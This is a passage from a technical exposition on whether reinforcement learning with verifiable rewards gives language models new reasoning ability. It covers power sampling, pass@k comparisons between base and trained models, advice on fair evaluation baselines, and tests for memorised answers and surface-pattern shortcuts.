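The values in the power column are the squares of the three nonzero probabilities (0.198, 0.077 and 0.077), each divided by their sum, 0.352. The low-temperature column is calculated one token at a time. The base model begins with *a* 44.4% of the time and with *b* 55.6%. Squaring and rescaling these gives 39.0% and 61.0%. After *a*, the second token is always *b*. After *b*, the second token is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, so *ba* and *bb* each get half of the 61.0%.

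Lowering the temperature has made the most probable response rarer than it was in the base model. At a temperature near zero, that response would never appear, because it starts with a, and b is the likelier first token. In a mathematics problem, b might be a common first step that leads to many different confused attempts, while a might be a less common step that leads to a single clear solution.

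Karan and Du prove a more general version. Suppose one token has a single possible continuation, and a rival token's probability is spread evenly over $N$ continuations. Low temperature always gives more weight to whichever token is more probable overall. The power distribution gives more weight to the token with the single continuation unless the rival is more than $N^{1-1/\alpha}$ times as probable. With 16 continuations and $\alpha=4$, that factor is 8.

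### Rewriting an answer at random

Sampling directly from the power distribution is infeasible because its denominator sums over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which physicists devised in the 1950s for this kind of problem. The algorithm compares only two responses at a time, so the denominator cancels.

1. Start with a response $x$.
2. Pick a position in it at random, keep everything before that position, and have the model write the rest again. Call the result $x'$.
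3. Compute the acceptance probability

$$A(x',x)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

4. With probability $A$, replace $x$ with $x'$. Otherwise keep $x$. Go back to step 2.

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that rewriting $x$ produces $x'$. In the two-token example, suppose the current response is *ba*, and the base model rewrites it from the first token as *ab*. The first fraction is $(0.444/0.278)^2$, or 2.56. The second is $0.278/0.444$, or 0.625, because the model is more likely to write *ab* than *ba*. The product is 1.6, so the program accepts the move. For a move from *ab* back to *ba*, the product is 0.625, so the program accepts it five times out of eight. If the program repeats this for long enough, it will spend 56.1% of its time at *ab*, which is the correct share. Without the second fraction, it would sample responses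 in proportion to the cube of their probabilities instead of the square, because the base model already proposes probable responses more often.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, which may be very long for responses of hundreds of tokens. The program therefore builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it tries ten times to rewrite the text so far, starting from any point in it. The base model does the rewriting at temperature 0.25, and $\alpha$ is 4.

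Karan and Du estimate that their sampling method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a response of average length on their mathematics test. The total number of tokens grows with the square of the response's length, so long chains of thought require far more computation.

### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, the standard algorithm for RLVR. They ran GRPO on the training problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from the same source. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the version of GPQA they used has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are percentages correct, with one final response per problem.

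| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
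| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The Phi results are the least informative. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and GRPO barely improved it on the mathematics it trained on and made it worse at programming. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval therefore mostly reflects a poor training run.

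On MATH-500, GRPO raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 28.9 points over plain sampling. Lowering the base model's temperature raises it by 19.4 points with no extra compute, as the low-temperature column shows. Power sampling adds another 5.8 points but takes almost nine times the compute. Comparing GRPO only with plain sampling therefore credits training with the whole gain, although a lower temperature achieves about two thirds of it without training.

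Karan and Du also measured how probable the GRPO-trained model's responses were under the original base model. The responses clustered at the very top of the range, which is consistent with sharpening. But training may have done more than sharpen, because a response can be probable at most tokens and still contain a few decisive choices that the base model would seldom make.

### A harder test

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on newer models and harder problems. They kept $\alpha=4$, sixteen blocks and ten rewriting attempts per block, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling improved three base models by 2.35 to 3.50 points over standard sampling at temperature 0.6. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, went from 71.10% to 73.45%, while its GRPO-trained counterpart scored 84.37%.

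These gains are much smaller than the 25 points that Karan and Du report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mostly because the baselines differ. Their 25 points are the gain over plain sampling, but in their experiments power sampling gained between 3.0 and 7.8 points over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500.

The improvement was also in how reliably the model solved problems. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and standard sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that standard sampling never did.

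Power sampling did not help on AIME. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 13.75% on the 2025 competition, against 13.33% for greedy decoding, and 10.00% on the three competitions from 2022 to 2024, against 11.11%. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it did worse than greedy decoding on both competitions that Zhang and colleagues tried. Each competition has only 30 problems and they ran greedy decoding once, so one more correct answer would have raised its score on a single competition by 3.3 points. Still, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00% to 19.32% across all 120 problems, and no power-sampling result comes near that.

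Power sampling also made the long responses worse. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues tried applying power sampling only at positions where a classifier predicted that the base model and the reasoning model would disagree strongly. That made no difference either. It scored 9.84%, compared with 10.00% for standard sampling.

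So sharpening at this budget cannot explain the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME. The base model may still have had the ability, since in the same paper it recovered most of that gain when the trained model supplied about 4% of its tokens.

### Probable answers and correct answers

A formula in Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, suggests why the method might work on one test and fail on the other. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is

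$$\pi^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for response $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every correct response gains the same factor over every wrong one, however improbable it was. Power sampling amounts to using the response's own log-probability as the reward, so it favours probable responses whether or not they are correct.

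A problem might have three possible responses: a wrong one with probability 0.6, a correct one with 0.3, and another wrong one with 0.1. The power distribution with $\alpha=4$ puts 94% of the probability on the more probable wrong response, while a reward that multiplies the weight of correct responses by ten puts 81% on the correct one. A base model that gets 71% of its MATH-500 attempts right will usually have a correct response among its most probable ones, but one that gets 10% right on AIME often will not. This is probably a large part of the explanation, though the damage to long responses must have contributed too.

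Talwar and colleagues also tested whether power sampling reaches its target. They ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps and compared it with a simple hill climber, which ignores the second fraction in the acceptance rule. At high $\alpha$ the two behaved similarly. Rewritten passages differ in log-probability by tens of units, and a difference of 20 is a factor of about 500 million in probability, so the rewrites the sampler accepted were almost always more probable, and it then got stuck.

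Power-SMC, a faster method from 2026, keeps a population of partial responses and repeatedly copies the ones with the most weight. It had a similar problem. After 64 tokens, only about eight of the 64 partial responses still had much weight, and by the end the whole population had only six distinct beginnings.

If these methods only pick probable text, a simpler way of picking it should work as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 responses in parallel at low temperature, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable partial responses and duplicated them. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, a true base model, low temperature alone scored 63.1%, Power-SMC 70.6% and this simpler method 70.0%. On GPQA, all the methods scored within three points of each other. They did not test the original Metropolis–Hastings sampler on these benchmarks, so the comparison applies to it only by analogy.

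Training models to match the power distribution directly got much closer to it than sampling did. It clearly improved on low-temperature sampling only where the starting model already suited the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. The weaker Phi model gained 1.9 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GPQA. Both models were already instruction-tuned.

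On the true base model, training collapsed into very short responses, and Talwar and colleagues report no score. Each extra token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response is about 13,000 times as probable as a hundred-token one, and with $\alpha=4$ the ratio becomes roughly $3\times10^{16}$. The samplers avoid this collapse only because they never reach their target distribution. Karan and Du's gain therefore looks real and seems to come from searching for probable responses, but their theory of why it works looks mistaken. Their result is still good evidence that ordinary sampling understates what base models can do.

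### A checklist for a fair baseline

Two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model. Using plain sampling on MATH-500, Karan and Du measured 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Talwar and colleagues, who allowed about half as many tokens, measured 39.0%. That gap is larger than many published gains from training, so readers of a comparison between a base model and a reasoning model should check five things.

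1. **Prompt.** Using the same prompt for both models is tidy, but it may suit only one of them. Zhang and colleagues put every question in a chat format, and their base model sometimes carried on writing the format instead of solving the problem. When they made it begin with "Alright", the reasoning model's usual first word, its AIME score rose from 10.00% to 13.23%. A fair test tries several prompts on separate problems and keeps the best for each model. A worked example of an easy, unrelated problem is fine, but one that contains the method for solving the test problems is not.

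2. **Answer format.** A grading program that reads only the last boxed answer will mark a correct but unboxed answer wrong. When Zhang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, 40.8% of the model's responses had no valid final answer and 7.1% were correct. If the missing answers had been right as often as the others, fixing the format alone would have brought the score to about 12%. By step 50 it was 41.3%, so most of the gain had another source. A paper that does not report the share of missing answers leaves its readers unable to do this sum.

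3. **Length limit.** The limit has to leave both models room to finish. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, the base model wrote 3,248 tokens on average and the reasoning model 6,504, so a limit of 4,000 would have mainly hurt the reasoning model. For a base model, the usual danger is that it rambles or repeats itself until it hits the limit. The share of responses cut off should be reported for each model.

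4. **Sampling settings.** Each model needs its own best temperature, again chosen on separate problems, and greedy decoding belongs in the comparison because it costs nothing extra. Several runs are necessary on small tests. Across repeated evaluations by Zhang and colleagues, the same base model scored anywhere from about 8.2% to 10.26% on the same 120 problems.

5. **Compute.** A method that spends nine times as many tokens per answer should face other ways of spending them, such as picking the most probable of nine ordinary responses or taking the most common answer. Reinforcement learning has a large cost that the developer pays once, while power sampling costs extra on every question. Which is cheaper depends on how many questions people will ask.

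## Counting what each model solves in many attempts

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will almost always seem unable to solve it in a single attempt, however good the prompt. Researchers therefore let the base model and the reasoning model try each problem many times, and count the problems that each solves at least once. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues used it to argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable but does not let it solve problems its base model could not. Much of the later dispute is about whether pass@k can support that conclusion.

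### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a researcher samples $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ of them are correct. Pass@k is the chance that $k$ responses picked at random from the $n$ include at least one correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ responses that are all wrong. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, 56 of the 252 possible groups are all wrong, so pass@5 is 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. The formula above is unbiased, whereas putting the observed success rate, $c/n$, into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. In this example, it gives 67%.

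The estimate varies least when $n$ is much larger than $k$. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the last point is just the fraction of problems with at least one correct response. AIME has so few problems that a single lucky response can visibly move that point.

### How two curves can cross

In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves seven of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other three.

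| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 70.0% |

The trained model is more than eight times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but its success rate never exceeds 70% however many attempts it gets, and the base model overtakes it at the 24th. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain the crossings seen in real models the same way, arguing that training pushes the success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others.

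### The comparison that started the argument

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another team had already trained these with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues added two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500, the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions, and two harder sets, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics with images, but those starting models had already been post-trained, so the results don't show what RLVR adds to a base model.

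Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. This prompt probably handicapped the base models, but they still overtook the RLVR models on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the stronger RLVR models led by up to about 30 points at $k=1$ but fell behind with more attempts.

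The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and kept 821 others for testing.

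| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model more than doubled its first-attempt score on the test problems and lost less than a point at 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 3.2 points on the first attempt and lost 4.4 at 256, while its first-attempt score on the training problems kept climbing. That looks like overfitting, so part of the decline may come from training for too long on too few problems. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared, three finished very slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the test problems, and the lowest finished 2.1 points below it.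 These runs are stronger evidence that RLVR did not expand what the model can solve than that RLVR shrank it.

The perplexity test asked whether the base model would write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a response the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, the perplexity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T}}$$

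and lower values mean a more expected text. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. The base model found the trained model's responses about as expected as the most expected of its own.

The test covers only two problems and, like Karan and Du's similar measurement, can miss a few decisive choices. If every token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, yet the base model would make all ten of those choices about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The test shows that the base model assigns a high average probability to the tokens the trained model writes, but this is weak evidence that the base model would find the same solutions.

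By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its own base model at every $k$. So pass@k at large $k$ can detect an expansion in what a model can solve, and the flat results for RLVR are not simply due to a ceiling in the tests. But distillation gave the model outside information, which RLVR does not.

The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In their talk there, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary check of Magistral Medium, a far stronger model trained purely with RLVR. They limited their claim to RLVR as currently practiced in the open-source community, and left open whether larger training runs, better exploration or tool use would change the result.

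### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On AIME, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time, so a base model that often writes nonsense and then a number could do well at large $k$ without solving any problems.

Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Guessing hardly helps in programming, where a solution has to pass every test, and the curves crossed there too. They also read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems with easily guessed answers, the base model had at least one valid chain for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

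One of the base model's chains that they print as correct shows how hard such judgements are. In the problem, a town has 900 people, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all own a bag of sweets. The task is to find how many own all four, given that 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The model goes wrong twice and notices both times before setting up the right equation. It then adds the four ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether a reader accepts the chain depends on how strictly they treat arithmetic errors when the method is sound.

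Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula, except that $c$ is the number of responses in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-32B and from DAPO-32B, the same model after RLVR. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought three times.

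The base model caught up again when only the answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every $K$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On a 2024 problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place and still got the right answer, 480. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model solves most of those problems within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

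The judge is the weakest part of this experiment. Its instructions list missing steps as an error, which may count against a base model's short solutions more than a reasoning model's long ones. False approvals create a bias in the other direction, because they add up over many attempts. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed chains, and the base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 100 times, the problem has a 63% chance of counting as solved. Judging three times helps less than it might, because the same model can repeat its mistake. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, and the gap on AIME 2025 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

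They also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning even though its reward depends only on the answer. The main condition is that correct chains of reasoning lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones do. Suppose 20% of chains are correct, and that correct chains give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average advantage is then +1.46 for a correct chain and −0.36 for a flawed one. The proof covers only the training problems, and its result could hold even if the model only repeated correct chains it already wrote, but more often. The effect is slow. After 180 steps of their training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues extend their claim to programming in the version that appeared at ICLR 2026.

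### A better model with less variety

A model can also fall behind at large $k$ because its attempts have become less varied. If it settles on one approach to a problem and that approach is wrong, a thousand attempts will mostly repeat the mistake. A weaker model that chooses approaches almost at random may find the right one by chance. The weaker model will then have the higher pass@k, even though few people would prefer to use it.

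Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. Entropy measures randomness and is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. On AMC 2023, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. At large $k$, the trained model then did slightly better than it had at 0.6 but still worse than the base model.

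But more random wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied approaches. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that one RLVR model's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so its wording became more varied and its answers less so. A higher temperature may therefore fail to bring back approaches that the model no longer tries. A different prompt might bring them back, so a fair test should look for ways to elicit abilities from both the trained model and the base model.

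### Long tasks and reliable steps

The strongest reason to doubt that RLVR only sharpens the base model is that success rates multiply across the steps of a task. If a task has twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew would therefore let it complete tasks it almost never completed before.

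Wang and colleagues tested this with four made-up systems of rules, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. They trained models with GRPO only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least an eighth of the time after training, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

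A model that fails 128 times may still be able to do the task. In Wang and colleagues' example, each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, so the whole succeeds 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts have a 27% chance of including a success. But a rise from at most about 2% to 60% is still large. Most of the models they trained were already instruction-tuned, so the result is more about reinforcement learning than about base models. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

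This ability is new in the sense that it combines old ones. Whether the starting model was incapable of the task depends on what help it gets. If a program could check each of the twenty steps before the model moved on, a model with a 50% success rate per step would need only about 40 step attempts on average to finish. Pass@k checks only the end result, so it makes long tasks look much harder than they would be with a checker for every step.

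### Counting gains and losses separately

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, partly on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, and found tasks that the trained model solved and the starting model never did. The starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned to write long chains of thought.

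Four of the researchers behind ProRL then worked with Wu and colleagues on a closer count. They found that the starting model often gave its puzzle answers in a form that the grading program did not accept. Asked for the prime factors of 561, it would write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the program accepted only the right-hand side, and it put spaces between the letters of palindromes. The trained model had learned the format because it had been trained on Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the grading more tolerant, and the starting model then caught up completely on nine kinds of puzzle. On hard graph-colouring problems, for instance, it solved 12% on the first attempt and the trained model solved 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them.

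The trained model kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts. On some others, the base model overtook it. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had 30% and the base model 40%.

Wu and colleagues also sorted questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall by which model solved them at least once. Each model had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question.

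| Model after RLVR | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are due to chance. A question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in a run of that length, so two such runs of the same model would give different results for it almost half the time. Comparing the starting model with itself would show how many "gains" and "losses" appear without any training. Chance alone could easily produce 16 gains and 23 losses, but not plausibly 48 gains and 175 losses.

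Blind guessing would find 99.97% of AIME answers with 8,192 attempts, so the AIME part of the count is weak evidence about reasoning. The losses on Minerva are harder to explain by guessing, because answers there take many forms. The first version of the ProRL model lost 22 questions on Minerva and gained none.

Training can also change which questions a model solves without changing the total. AceReason-Nemotron 7B and its starting model each solved 12 of 50 language questions, but only ten of those were the same.

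Wu and colleagues compared RLVR with imitation of worked solutions, using the same base model and dataset for both. On Minerva, the RLVR model solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt and the imitation-trained model 36.0%. After 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model had solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RLVR model 55.2%. So neither the base model nor the choice of problems explains why the RLVR model solved the fewest.

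Training length may matter, but the evidence conflicts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RLVR first concentrates on solutions the model already favours, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, and widens that range only after prolonged training. In a 300-step run by Wu and colleagues, two of the six benchmarks showed the opposite order, with small net gains partway through and net losses by the end. Supporters of the two-stage account can reply that 300 steps is still early, but unless they specify how many steps are enough, no run could count against the account.

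### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by repeating three stages. First, they sampled 256 responses to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of those problems. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

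Three rounds of the new procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the new procedure, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 cases unsolved.

The teacher's solutions are outside information, so this doesn't show that a model can surpass its base model through reward alone. Cai and colleagues compare only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full procedure, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from the reinforcement learning. If a few dozen solutions were enough, that would still be interesting, because distillation usually takes far more.

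But the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt here and only 16.7% of them in 256 attempts. The paper doesn't state a limit on response length. If a low limit cut the model off, or the grading program missed its answers, some of the newly solved problems may reflect shorter or tidier responses. Only one of the five starting models, Qwen2.5-7B, was a true base model. After the procedure, it solved 15 of the 50 problems it had previously failed to solve.

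### What the counts can justify

If the base model solves, by valid reasoning and within $k$ attempts, every test problem that the trained model solves, then training did not make those problems solvable for the first time. Anyone with a program that recognizes correct answers could use the base model instead, with up to $k$ times as much computation per question. Without such a program, one correct answer among a thousand is almost useless, because nobody can pick it out. The result also doesn't carry over to longer problems, where the trained model's greater reliability at each step may matter far more.

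If the trained model solves a problem that the base model misses in all $k$ attempts, the base model's success rate is probably below $3/k$. That is about 0.3% for 1,024 attempts and 0.02% for 16,384. The bound applies only to the prompt, sampling settings and length limit tested, and it is meaningless if the grading program rejects the base model's answer format. A careful claim would be that training raised the success rate from below 0.3% to, say, 60% under stated conditions.

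In published counts for models of up to 32 billion parameters, RLVR without a teacher mostly made models much more reliable but led them to solve few new problems. These counts do not show a fixed limit, since Wang and colleagues got clear gains on problems built from steps that the training had covered, and the ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model on a few kinds of puzzle. In both cases, the network may have learned a new procedure or become more reliable at an old one, and the counts would be the same either way.

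## Ruling out memorised answers and surface patterns

Pass@k counts a correct answer the same whether the model worked it out, remembered it or used a shortcut. A model can remember an answer if the test problem, or a close copy, was in its training data. A shortcut relies on a surface feature that usually goes with the right answer. In her Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out numbers with a hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture changed. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they could not answer themselves, Hans failed. Researchers test language models similarly, by changing a problem so that memory or a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

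### One problem in four forms

The apple problem is the opening example of a famous paper, so recent models have very likely seen its answer.

| Form | Problem | Right answer | Telltale wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? | 9 | |
| New names and numbers | A bakery has 41 eggs, uses 17 for cakes and buys 8 more. How many does it have? | 32 | 9, from memory |
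| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "Two of the new apples are smaller than the rest." | 9 | 7, from subtracting the two small apples |
| Changed rule | The original, with every number written in base 8 | 11 | 9, from working in base 10 |

Changing the numbers in a problem rules out a memorised answer, but the model could still be using a memorised template such as "subtract the second number and add the third". Adding an irrelevant fact that contains a number can expose a model that uses every number it sees. Researchers can also change a rule, as in Mitchell's test of doing arithmetic in another number base, or write entirely new problems of the same difficulty and compare average scores.

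The weakness of all these tests is that the new version may be harder. Most people add more slowly and less accurately in base 8 than in base 10, even though they know how to add. A drop in score is good evidence of memorisation only if the two versions are equally hard for someone who has seen neither.

### School problems, new and altered

In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI published *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, particularly those in the Phi and Mistral families. The scores of the strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have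 larger drops, but the correlation was moderate, so memorised problems were probably only part of the cause.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the altered problems. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.2% on the original test to an average of 94.9% on the altered problems.

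Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Across models, accuracy fell by up to 65%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 94.9% to 77.4%. Some of the drop may reflect a reasonable habit of using every number given, because school problems rarely include irrelevant ones.

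The weakness persisted into 2025. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer by adding unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as one about cats sleeping most of their lives. Doubling a low error rate still leaves most answers correct, so the result is more a sign of unreliability than of an inability to do the mathematics.

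Harder problems show signs of contamination too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with versions that did not write long chains of thought, giving both the same number of tokens. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and better by a wider margin on AIME 2025. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data. This is weak evidence, because each competition has only 30 problems.

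### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed an assumption in each of eleven tasks. Models had to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, write code for a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A separate question checked whether the model had understood the change. GPT-4 and the other models tested often managed the altered tasks, but did substantially and consistently worse than on the usual versions. So the models had learned something more general than a list of answers, but what they had learned worked best under the conditions most common in their training data.

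*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and varied how likely the decoded text was. GPT-4 got 51% right when the text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. The decoding steps are identical in both cases, so this is cleaner evidence of reliance on surface patterns than a drop in accuracy in base 9. When the same group tested o1-preview in 2024, it decoded about 92% of the likeliest texts and 47% of the least likely, so accuracy was much higher after reasoning training but still depended heavily on how likely the text was.

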